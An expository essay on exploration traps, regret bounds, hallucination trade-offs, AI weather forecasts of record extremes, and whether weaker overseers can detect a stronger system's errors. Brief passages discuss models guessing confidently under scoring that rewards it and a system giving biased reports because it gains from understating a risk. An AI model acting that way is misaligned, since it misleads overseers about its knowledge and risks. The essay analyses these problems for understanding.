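Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two options. The safe option always gives a reward of 0.5, and the learner knows this. The risky option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so it averages 0.6, but the learner doesn't know that. The learner can exploit, by choosing the option that looks best so far, or explore, by trying another option to learn more about it. It has to trade one off against the other because exploring usually gives less reward in that round than exploiting.

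Suppose the learner tries the risky option once and from then on picks whichever option has the higher average so far. In 40% of cases the first try pays nothing, so the risky option's average is 0 and the learner switches to the safe option. It never sees another result from the risky one, so that average stays at 0, and the learner earns 0.1 less per round than it could have.

A learner whose first try succeeds can still go wrong later. Suppose it stays with the risky option in a tie but switches as soon as failures outnumber successes. Let x be the chance that it ever switches. With probability 0.4, the first try fails and it switches immediately. With probability 0.6, the first try succeeds, and the learner switches only if it later loses its lead of one success and then falls one behind. Each of those two steps has chance x, so x = 0.4 + 0.6x². The solution that applies here is x = 2/3,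 so two-thirds of learners that follow this rule end up with the worse option for good.

Overestimates don't last like this, because a learner that estimates the risky option's value at 0.9 keeps choosing it, and the results pull its estimate down towards the true value of 0.6. Averaged over many learners, the final estimate is about 0.31, roughly half the true value.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. They used the effect to explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. These people and organisations may have no such dislike and may just be repeating what worked. That habit is enough to bias them against risky and new options, which can easily look worse at first than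 they are.

Slower learning reduces the effect. If our learner tries the risky option ten times before judging it, the chance that its average is below 0.5 falls from 40% to about 17%. After a hundred tries it is about 2%. Denrell and March found that imprecise learning and unreliable memory help too. But all of these protections also keep the learner longer with options that really are bad. If the risky option succeeded only 40% of the time, the learner would lose an average of 10 points over a hundred tries, compared with 0.1 on a single try.

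The bias can appear even if the learner doesn't avoid an option completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that take smaller samples of options they believe are inferior.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved a general version of this result in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct*. For example, suppose a learner tosses two fair coins once each, then tosses whichever did better a second time, choosing coin A in a tie. If A first shows heads (probability 1/2), it gets a second toss, and its share of heads averages 0.75. If both coins show tails (1/4), A also gets a second toss and averages 0.25. If A shows tails and B shows heads (1/4), A stays at 0. Overall, A's share of heads averages 0.4375, below the fair coin's true rate of 0.5. B's average is the same.

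The theorem covers any procedure that meets two conditions. First, with everything else equal, a better average for an option must never make the procedure less likely to choose it again. Second, when the procedure passes over an option, that option's exact results must not affect which of the others it picks. Each option's observed average is then lower, in expectation, than its true average, unless the number of times the procedure tries that option doesn't depend on its results. Nie and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial that assigns more patients to the treatments that start well, and so underestimates the effect of every treatment.

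They suggest a statistical correction and also test a simpler remedy, which is to hold back a separate set of data. An overseer can also use the theorem to predict the direction of an error without knowing much about the learner. If an agent has dropped an option after a few poor results, its records probably make that option look worse than it is.

### Learning traps in people

The same thing can happen without bad luck. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) studied a trap that comes from selective attention. They note that earlier work usually explained the hot stove effect by experience with a single option whose payoffs are random.

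Suppose you must decide whether to open parcels of different colours and shapes. You lose a point for opening a blue square parcel and gain a point for opening any other. After opening a blue square one, you might conclude that all blue parcels are bad. You then leave them all closed, including the round ones that would have earned you a point. Your rule is simpler than the true one, and it fits everything you see from then on.

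*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) defines a learning trap as a stable false belief that survives extensive experience. In the experiments, people reliably fell into an attentional trap, attending to one feature when the true rule depended on two, even when the researchers made changes that should have helped. The rule wasn't too hard for them, because they mostly attended to both features when they saw every outcome, but mostly to one when they saw only the outcomes of their own choices.

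Children may miss less than adults do. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* describes three studies in which preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true structure of the task better. Exploring can reduce a learner's rewards in such tasks, so those who learn more don't necessarily earn more.

### How much exploration is enough?

A learner can avoid getting stuck by occasionally returning to options that look inferior. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved how often it must do so. Regret is how much less the learner earns than it would by always choosing the best option. Their theorem applies to consistently good learners, whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of rounds, whatever the true payoffs are. This excludes a learner that always picks the risky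 option, which does perfectly in our example but badly wherever the safe option is better.

In the long run, a consistently good learner must try each inferior option at least about (ln n)/I times in n rounds. The number I measures how quickly results distinguish the inferior option from the best one. If the inferior option pays 1 with chance a, and the best one with chance b, then

I = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

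If two options have success chances of 0.5 and 0.6, and the learner knows neither chance, then I is about 0.0204. The learner must therefore try the worse option about 49 ln n times in n rounds, which is roughly 680 times in a million rounds and 1,000 times in a billion.

The logarithm appears because a good option can do badly by chance for a long time. After m tries, the chance that the best option would have done as poorly as the inferior one is about e^(−mI). A learner that wrongly gives up on the best option loses something in nearly all n rounds. To keep the expected loss small, m must be large enough that e^(−mI) is about 1/n, which gives m ≈ (ln n)/I.

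More computing power doesn't lower this bound, because the learner can get the information it lacks only by trying the options. Prior knowledge can lower it. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) considered a learner that knows the average payoff of the better of two options and the gap Δ between them, but not which option is which. Their algorithm's regret never exceeds Δ + 16/Δ, however long it runs. For a gap of 0.1, that is about 160. Similarly, a system that has read about other people's trials may be able to skip some of its own, but it then depends on those accounts being right.

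A learner also loses little by exploring, compared with what it earns. In the example, it loses about 68 of a possible 600,000 points over a million rounds. So if the loss from each mistake is limited, even a very strong learner has little reason to stop exploring.

### Two doors

A trap, as distinct from a learning trap, is an action whose harm nobody can undo, so the learner can't use anything it learns from it. Suppose a learner must go through one of two doors, one fatal and one safe, and nothing marks which is which. If it takes the left door with probability p, its chance of survival is p if the left door is safe and 1 − p if the right door is safe. These add up to 1, so no policy can give it more than a 50% chance of survival in both cases. Intelligence doesn't help, because the learner has no evidence to reason from.

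Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). They point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes the problem doesn't occur, for example by resetting the learner after each episode. Other work compares an agent only with what it could still achieve from its current position. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

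### A universal agent that never explores

A learner that expects exploration to lead into a trap may never explore. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, predicts by Solomonoff induction and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, as long as that policy's expected future reward stays above some tiny amount.

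They call this prior "dogmatic". It gives most of its weight to an extra hypothesis, that the world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the tiny reward is 0.01. While the agent follows the policy, the extra hypothesis makes the same predictions as Solomonoff's ordinary mixture, so no observation can change their relative probabilities, and the agent keeps giving the extra hypothesis a probability of about 99%. Even a departure that would bring the maximum reward in a normal world is worth less than 0.01 to the agent, while following the policy is worth more than 0.01, so the agent never departs.

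This prior still gives some weight to every computable world, which is all that good prediction requires. Its total log loss is at most 8 bits more than the ordinary mixture's on any data. The agent also learns to predict correctly how well its own policy will do. Comparing its forecasts with events would not reveal its false belief, because that belief concerns only actions it never takes.

Leike and Hutter chose the prior to cause trouble, and they say we should regard it as unnatural. Their result shows that an agent guaranteed to predict well can still act badly, but not that realistic agents will. Deliberate exploration would solve the problem, but they note that the known way to add it requires the agent to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

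### Asking for help

A learner may not have to try dangerous actions if it can ask a mentor who already knows about them. In the method that Plaut and colleagues analyse, the learner records the situations in which the mentor has shown it what to do. In each new situation, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. If the mentor has shown that action in a similar enough situation, the learner usually takes it. Otherwise it asks the mentor and copies what the mentor does.

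As the number of steps grows, the average gap between the learner's reward and the mentor's provably shrinks to zero or below. The share of steps on which the learner asks also shrinks to zero. Both results hold even when some actions are irreversible and the learner never sees the same situation twice.

The guarantee needs several assumptions. The most important is that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, the learner would need a measure of similarity that put the two far apart. So the learner still depends on an inductive bias, now in its measure of similarity. It must also measure that similarity perfectly, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar situation. Nobody knows how to build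 a system that can do this.

The learner must also know a set of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) showed in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that without such a limit, a learner that asks for help less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one.

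The proven rates are slow, too. If it takes d numbers to describe a situation, the limit on questions in T steps grows like T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)). Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would allow questions on about 3% of steps for d = 1 but on 53% for d = 10. Getting that 53% down to 1% would take about 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could improve these bounds a lot.

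I think the theorem suggests that the mentor is the larger difficulty for superhuman systems. It compares the learner only with the mentor, and a mentor who doesn't know which door is fatal can't help the learner avoid it.

 

A learner without a mentor can sometimes decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner that can always abstain for a reward of 0, or act for a reward of at most 1 but with no limit on the possible loss. Their algorithm acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones that a mistake can't be catastrophic. They prove that if every situation is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret shrinks to zero. A learner that abstains doesn't find out what would have happened if it had acted, so a cautious learner may never discover that an unfamiliar situation was safe.

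### How well do language models explore?

Language models that act as agents often settle on an option too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, a 2026 paper, a model chose which of two other agents to delegate work to in each of 50 rounds, and one agent was better than the other. The researchers ran the experiment 30 times. The models typically settled on one agent within the first few rounds and kept it to the end, and in many runs it was the worse one. A standard algorithm that favours rarely tried options mostly chose the better agent but occasionally tried the other.

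*Failing to Explore* (2026) compares models against simple strategies that explore first and exploit later. The simple strategies won on every task, however many tries were allowed. In one task, the goal was to find the highest point of a hidden landscape. The small model Qwen2.5-7B often found a minor peak early and spent most of its remaining tries close to it.

Larger models seem to explore more, at least up to a point. In preliminary tests for *Semantic Bandits* (2026), two models with 8 billion parameters explored too little, while Qwen3-14B did about as well as a model more than twice its size. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) also tested GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 in its study of how poorly current models explore. It found that training smaller models to explore improved their performance in settings such as simulated households and science labs. None of these experiments used the strongest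 models of late 2026, which may do better.

A language model's prior knowledge can help or hurt its exploration. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) found that models were useful for exploring large sets of options with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest good candidates. But the models were worse than simple linear regression at using past results to choose the best option. *Semantic Bandits* concludes that what the options' names mean to a model biases its exploration. This bias helps when the names are informative but causes systematic errors when they are misleading.

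Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward, could narrow the model's exploration as the hot stove effect does, because a solution it rarely tries has few chances to earn a reward. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) examined models trained on repeated choices like the one between our safe and risky options. The models' results improved a lot, but largely because they had learned more sophisticated exploitation.

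Researchers disagree about whether such training also narrows the range of problems a model can solve. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given very many.

To see how both can be true, suppose the original model solves each of two problems in 20% of attempts, while the trained model solves one in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 45% of the problems on average and the original solves 20%. With twenty attempts per problem, the original has a 99% chance of solving each, while the trained model still solves only one.

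Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reached the opposite conclusion later that year. They trained a small model for longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model got wrong on every attempt. The two findings may be compatible, since the effect could depend on how long the training lasts and what it covers. Counting successes over many attempts is also an imperfect measure, because a model with enough attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

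## Do stronger learners trade one class of error for another?

Stronger learners sometimes trade one kind of error for another. Training that improves a model's first attempts, for example, may narrow what it can do given many attempts, and learners also have to balance bias against variance and exploration against exploitation. But a learner can also reduce both kinds of error at once, and an overseer who measures only one kind can't tell whether the other fell or rose.

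### A detector with a threshold

Suppose a detector must decide whether a reading contains a signal. Readings without a signal follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and readings with a signal follow the same curve centered on 1. The detector raises an alarm when the reading exceeds a threshold, so it can miss a signal or raise a false alarm.

With the threshold at the midpoint, 0.5, the detector misses 31% of signals and raises a false alarm on 31% of readings without a signal. Lowering the threshold to 0 cuts misses to 16% but increases false alarms to 50%. The pairs of error rates at all possible thresholds make up the detector's frontier, and changing the threshold only moves the detector along it.

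A stronger detector might separate signal from noise by three standard deviations, so that readings with a signal centre on 3. The noise is unchanged, so both detectors raise the same number of false alarms at any threshold.

| Threshold | False alarms, either detector | Misses, weaker detector | Misses, stronger detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 31% | 0.6% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 69% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 93% | 31% |

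With its threshold at the midpoint, 1.5, the stronger detector makes each type of error only 7% of the time, so the frontier has moved. But with the threshold at 2.5, it misses 31% of signals, the same share as the weaker detector missed at 0.5. Someone who counted only misses would see no improvement, even though false alarms had become fifty times rarer.

The stronger detector never has to make more errors of either kind than the weaker one. With enough random noise added to its readings, it would behave exactly like the weaker detector, so it can match any pair of error rates the weaker one can achieve.

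Someone still has to choose the threshold. The best choice depends not only on the detector's strength but also on how common signals are and how bad each error is. Say 100 of 10,000 readings contain a signal. At the midpoint, the stronger detector misses about 7 signals and raises about 660 false alarms. If both errors are equally bad, the best threshold is about 3.03, where the detector misses 51 of the 100 signals but raises only 12 false alarms. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be in screening for a treatable cancer, the midpoint is best.

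### Hallucination and breadth

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves a trade-off between consistency and breadth in programs that generate text. In its model, a language is an infinite set of valid strings, which we can think of as true statements. The generator is given a list of candidate languages and random examples from one of them, but isn't told which one. Consistency means that, as the examples accumulate, the generator comes to output only valid strings that it hasn't yet seen. If it outputs an invalid string, it hallucinates. Breadth means that it comes to be able to output every valid string it hasn't yet seen.

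No generator can achieve both goals if the list of candidates isn't identifiable in the limit. A list is identifiable if some learner, given more and more valid examples, eventually settles on the right language. E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed decades ago that most interesting lists are not identifiable. The theorem also requires that a program could check whether the generator can output a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues show that this condition holds for any system that writes one token at a time, including current language models, even when they can run code.

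For example, suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are valid or exactly one is not. If the generator has seen thousands of examples but never statement 7, then 7 may be invalid, or it may just not have come up yet.

If we choose the order of the examples, we can make the generator exclude valid statements again and again. We hold back statement 1 and show the others in order. The generator would get the same examples if statement 1 were invalid, so to be consistent it must eventually stop being able to output it. We then show it statement 1 and hold back the next unseen statement until it excludes that one too, and so on. We eventually show it every statement, so all the ones it excluded were valid. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that random examples don't help either.

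Negative examples, which are invalid statements marked as invalid, help because the generator can assume that every statement is valid until an example shows otherwise. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with such examples a generator can achieve both goals for any countable list of languages. They suggest that feedback from people or programs that mark a model's outputs as wrong after the first stage of training could therefore be crucial for reducing hallucinations without making the model repetitive.

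The theorem doesn't imply that a model with a wide range must hallucinate often, because both goals are absolute. In our example, a generator could exclude only the lowest-numbered statement it hasn't seen. If there is an exception, all the statements before it eventually turn up, and from then on the generator excludes the right one. If there is no exception, the generator leaves out only one valid statement at a time, which fails the test of breadth but would hardly be noticed. A generator that gives up breadth can be consistent for any countable list, with a chance of failure that shrinks exponentially as the examples accumulate.

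In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) ask how often a generator must hallucinate. For countable lists, they cite an earlier result that a generator can stop making errors after some finite time and still cover half of the language. No generator can guarantee more than half, because it is not allowed to repeat the examples, which in the worst case make up the other half.

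Their own results concern uncountable collections of languages. For any error rate above zero, they construct a collection on which some generator achieves that rate but none achieves a lower one. They also construct collections with both a minimum error rate and a maximum breadth. In these, accepting more errors doesn't raise the maximum breadth, and giving up breadth doesn't lower the minimum error rate, so there is no trade-off between the two limits. But there are only countably many programs, so an uncountable collection must include languages that no program can define. These collections therefore probably reveal little about the errors of real language models.

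### Tests that reward guessing

Real models also make up facts for more ordinary reasons. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to both stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to match the statistics of a huge body of text. They prove that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Roughly, a pretrained model makes errors at least twice as often as it would misjudge statements in a test where half are valid and half are random errors.

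Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't read. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear only once is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would avoid these errors, but it would match the training text very badly. So the errors come from an objective that rewards matching the text, and they would occur even if the text contained no mistakes.

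Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but most tests discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each reliably answer the same 60 of 100 questions. The first answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. The second model scores higher, 70 points to 60, despite giving 30 wrong answers when the first gave none.

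If a wrong answer lost one point, the honest model would win by 60 to 40. With a penalty of c points, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for nine. The penalty works like the detector's threshold, and most tests set it at zero, so guessing always raises the expected score.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the widely used tests MMLU-Pro and GPQA don't offer "I don't know" as an option. The only test it finds that gives partial credit for uncertainty is WildBench, which grades answers to real users' questions out of ten. But WildBench's grading guide suggests that "I don't know" scores lower than a fair answer with minor hallucinations.

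We can't tell from the argument about incentives how much of the guessing comes from the tests, since developers also train their models on other things. But when Kalai and colleagues published a version of the argument in Nature in May 2026 (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*), they noted that even the best models still hallucinated, despite mitigations such as letting them look things up.

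*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. This is compatible with Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem, because a model that abstains gives up breadth, which the theorem allows.

### Do AI weather models miss the extremes?

In April 2026, a study seemed to find that AI models forecast the weather better than a physics-based model on ordinary days but worse on the days that matter most. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models learn from decades of past weather, while HRES solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere.

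A record in the study is a value more extreme than any at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each place and time separately.

Over all days, the AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at nearly every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated the ones that happened. The underestimate grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if the models had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Co-author Sebastian Engelke said in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based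 models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

### Why a good average looks too low

The AI models in that study were deterministic, meaning they gave one number for each place and time. Developers typically train such models to minimise squared error, and the number that does this is the average of the possible outcomes.

Suppose tomorrow's temperature has an 80% chance of being 30 °C and a 20% chance of being 40 °C. A forecast of 30 has an expected squared error of 0.2 × 10² = 20. A forecast of 32, the average, has an expected squared error of 0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 8² = 16, the lowest possible. So a model that minimizes expected squared error forecasts 32, a temperature that will not occur. If the local record is 38, the model never forecasts a new record in these conditions, although one occurs 20% of the time.

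Over all such days, the forecast is right on average, because it is 2 degrees too high on 80% of them and 8 degrees too low on 20%. But if we look only at the days that reached 40, it is always 8 degrees too low. We chose those days because the outcome was high, and the forecaster couldn't know in advance which days they would be.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that even a perfect forecast of the average is too low, in expectation, on days selected because they turned out extreme. A stricter definition of "extreme" can only widen the gap or leave it unchanged. For example, if outcomes follow a bell curve around a forecast of 35 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the forecast is about 3 degrees too low on days above 37 °C and 4.7 degrees too low on days above 39 °C. A shortfall that grows on more extreme days therefore doesn't prove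 that a model's forecasts are capped.

Averaging can explain why the AI models forecast too few records, but not why HRES had smaller errors on record days. Suppose HRES worked like a random draw from the same possibilities, forecasting 40 °C a fifth of the time and 30 °C otherwise. It would forecast the right number of records, unlike the average. But on the days that reached 40 °C, its forecasts would still average 32 °C, and its root-mean-square error would be 8.9 degrees, compared with 8 for always forecasting the average. Zhang and colleagues also knew about the selection problem, so they repeated part of the comparison on cases where both models had forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

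The choice of reference data seems to explain much of the rest, at least for temperature. Zhang and colleagues scored the main AI models against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and HRES against HRES-fc0, the starting conditions of its own forecasts. This is standard practice. HRES also beat versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather when they were scored against HRES-fc0. Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid and scored every model against both data sets. The table shows how well HRES and GraphCast forecast records two days ahead.

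| Records | Scored against | HRES: forecasts that came true | HRES: records it caught | GraphCast: forecasts that came true | GraphCast: records it caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ERA5 | 35% | 25% | 74% | 34% |
| Heat | HRES-fc0 | 44% | 68% | 40% | 40% |
| Wind | ERA5 | 25% | 43% | 62% | 22% |
| Wind | HRES-fc0 | 50% | 43% | 72% | 13% |

For heat, GraphCast makes fewer false alarms and misses fewer records than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES does better on both when the same forecasts are scored against HRES-fc0. For wind, GraphCast makes fewer false alarms but misses more records with either data set, as we'd expect from a forecast that smooths out peaks. HRES also has smaller errors in wind speed on record days with both data sets, so that part of the original finding holds up better.

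A deterministic forecast can also carry information about extremes that its raw numbers don't show. If a model always forecasts 32 before a possible 40, a user can learn to read 32 as a sign that 40 is possible. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated every model's forecasts in the same way and compared them on record-breaking events. GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that the recalibration used the same data as the test, so a forecaster might not achieve the full gain in practice.

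### Forecasts that give a range

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts of different possible futures. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble forecasting record-breaking events because they learn from the same historical data. Two studies tested this in October 2026.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined heat records over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. Even with a perfect 50-member ensemble, the outcome should exceed every member about once in 51 forecasts, and more often on days that turn out to be extreme.

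Wessel and colleagues also applied a simple statistical correction, fitted to older forecasts, to the physics ensemble. Afterwards, only 9–16% of records exceeded every member's forecast, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. Much of the physics ensemble's shortfall was therefore a systematic error that the correction could remove, so the original gap doesn't show that machine learning is better than physics at foreseeing extremes.

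But the correction made the physics ensemble forecast too many records. Three days ahead, the original ensemble forecast only about two-thirds as many records as occurred, while the corrected one forecast about 1.4 times as many. WeatherNext 2 was close to the right number. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for a record, 0 for none), penalises both misses and false alarms. On this score, WeatherNext 2 did 24% better than the original ensemble, and the corrected ensemble did 14% better. Both improved the trade-off between misses and false alarms, but the correction also shifted the balance towards false alarms.

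Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year, mainly against ERA5. All four beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records at every lead time, on a score that accounts for both the probability and the size of a record. For heat, their advantage generally grew with the margin by which the record was broken, whereas a cap would have made it shrink. However, only 28 cases over land were more than two standard deviations beyond the old record, and the physics ensemble had forecast such extremes about eight times too often.

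About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain in forecasting heat records two days ahead came from days when no record fell. It raised fewer false alarms but was hardly any better when a record did fall. But for cold records broken by a wide margin, all four AI models did better on the days when the records fell.

### Where the advantage weakens

The AI models' advantage over the physics ensemble shrinks at longer lead times. On heat records, the four models scored 18–34% better two days ahead, but only 2–10% better ten days ahead. On wind records, three of them scored 16–19% better two days ahead, while GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, scored 29% worse. Ten days ahead, only one of the four beat the physics ensemble on wind records broken by a wide margin.

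The results for ensembles also depend on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 were in both. They used HRES-fc0 for their main results, and developers had fine-tuned the AI models on it. Judged against HRES-fc0, the AI models clearly outperformed the physics ensemble. Judged against ERA5, the results were mixed. Judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models still did better, but by a smaller margin. At the stations, 50–52% of heat records exceeded every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble.

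Forecasts of tropical cyclones show that a model can improve on one kind of error but not another. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast a storm's position better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN underestimated the storms' peak winds, and the physics ensemble's wind forecasts were closer. FGN was first trained on ERA5, where cyclone winds are too weak, and later training on HRES-fc0 had not removed the error. This looks more like a systematic error from the training data than a necessary consequence of placing the storms well.

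The October studies are strong evidence against the claim that AI models in general can't forecast heat beyond the local record. They don't show how well these models extrapolate, because a record in one place may resemble weather from somewhere else in the model's training data. Both studies also cover a single year. Physics World reported in June 2026 that the team behind the original study was already testing probabilistic models too.

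### Which trade-offs can a better learner escape?

When a threshold sets the balance between two errors, as in the detector, a better learner can reduce both, and people can then argue about where to put the threshold. No learner can escape a proved trade-off, but the proof covers only the problem as stated. A generator given negative examples can avoid the conflict between consistency and breadth because it has more information to learn from, not because it is more capable.

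When the training objective or the test creates the trade-off, more capability may not help. A model that minimised squared error perfectly would still forecast 32 °C whenever 40 °C was possible, and a model that was better at exams would probably guess more convincingly. A different objective does help. The developers of the newer weather models rewarded them for getting the whole range of outcomes right, and their forecasts then included most of the heat records that had been missing, at least when measured against HRES-fc0.

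An overseer comparing two systems needs to know both the miss rate and the false alarm rate of each, since a system could have fewer misses just because its threshold for raising an alarm is lower. For a language model, this means counting wrong answers separately from "I don't know", which an ordinary accuracy score doesn't do.

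## Can a weaker observer find a stronger system's errors?

An overseer can't count a system's wrong answers without recognising them, and may be unable to recognise them if the system has more knowledge. If you can work out that a superhuman system's estimate is too high, the system can presumably work that out too and will already have lowered it.

### Efficiency and the market analogy

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on a reference website about AI alignment, uses this idea to define epistemic efficiency. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you, on some subject, if you can't predict the direction of its errors. Even a superintelligence won't know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you shouldn't expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could follow your reasoning and correct the estimate itself.

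The same agent can be efficient relative to one observer and not to another. Arbital advises an ordinary person who sees a modern chess program make a strange move to conclude that the move is better than it looks. A grandmaster with hours to think might be right to conclude that it is a mistake. The example illustrates the article's second kind of efficiency, instrumental efficiency, which means you can't think of a better way to achieve the agent's goals than the one it chose.

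An efficient agent can still make large errors. Suppose a system's estimate is 100 and, as far as you can tell, the truth is equally likely to be 60 or 140. You know the estimate is off by 40, but not in which direction, so you can't improve it. Moving it to 110, for example, would raise the expected squared error from 1,600 to 1,700. You might still sensibly decide not to rely on the estimate.

The article compares an efficient agent to the share prices of large companies. These prices are sometimes badly wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% change over the next month. We should be as sceptical of someone who claims to outdo an efficient agent as of someone who claims to beat the stock market.

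Share prices are hard to beat for a reason that doesn't apply to most AI systems, which weakens the analogy. Someone who notices that a share is too cheap buys it and pushes up the price, so the price comes to reflect what outsiders know. An AI system's answer doesn't change when an outsider notices a mistake in it, unless somebody tells the system or retrains it. Arbital describes a similar problem in corporations. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, because many traders had known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake but had no way to profit from correcting it.

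Forecasts that pool many people's knowledge can have systematic errors too. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some areas where the consequences are serious.

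### A short proof and its premises

A commenter on the Arbital article offers a proof that a superintelligence is efficient at every task. It has two premises:

1. An AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about.
2. A superintelligence is, by definition, better than people at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions.

If a person could predict one of these errors, then by the second premise the superintelligence could too, and by the first it would already have corrected it. So a person cannot predict any of these errors.

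The proof works if "better" means at least as good in every case, but a superhuman system may be better only on average. Suppose a system answers 990 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the ten it gets wrong share a recognisable feature. A person answers only 900 correctly, including those ten. If the person has noticed the feature, they can overrule the system on those ten, accept its answers to the rest, and get all 1,000 right.

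Without such a feature, the person's knowledge is of little use. If the system's ten errors and the person's hundred errors are unrelated, the two disagree on about 108 questions, and the system is right on 99 of them. The person is right on the other nine but can't tell which nine. So to correct a stronger system, an overseer needs to know which kinds of cases they judge better than the system does.

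The first premise assumes that a system can correct itself and that its answers are honest. Developers usually stop updating a model's weights when they release it, so until they retrain it, the model may keep making a mistake that it could detect with more thought. A system may also have a reason to mislead, and an overseer sees only its reports, which can be biased even if its estimates are efficient. If the system gains from understating a risk, the overseer can predict the direction of the error from that incentive alone, as we do with a salesman's claims.

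The proof also does not account for differences in resources. A person who works for a month may find a mistake in an answer that a program produced in a second. An observer with a frozen copy of the system can test it as often as they like, and can use Putnam's method to make its predictions fail whenever the observer controls the outcome.

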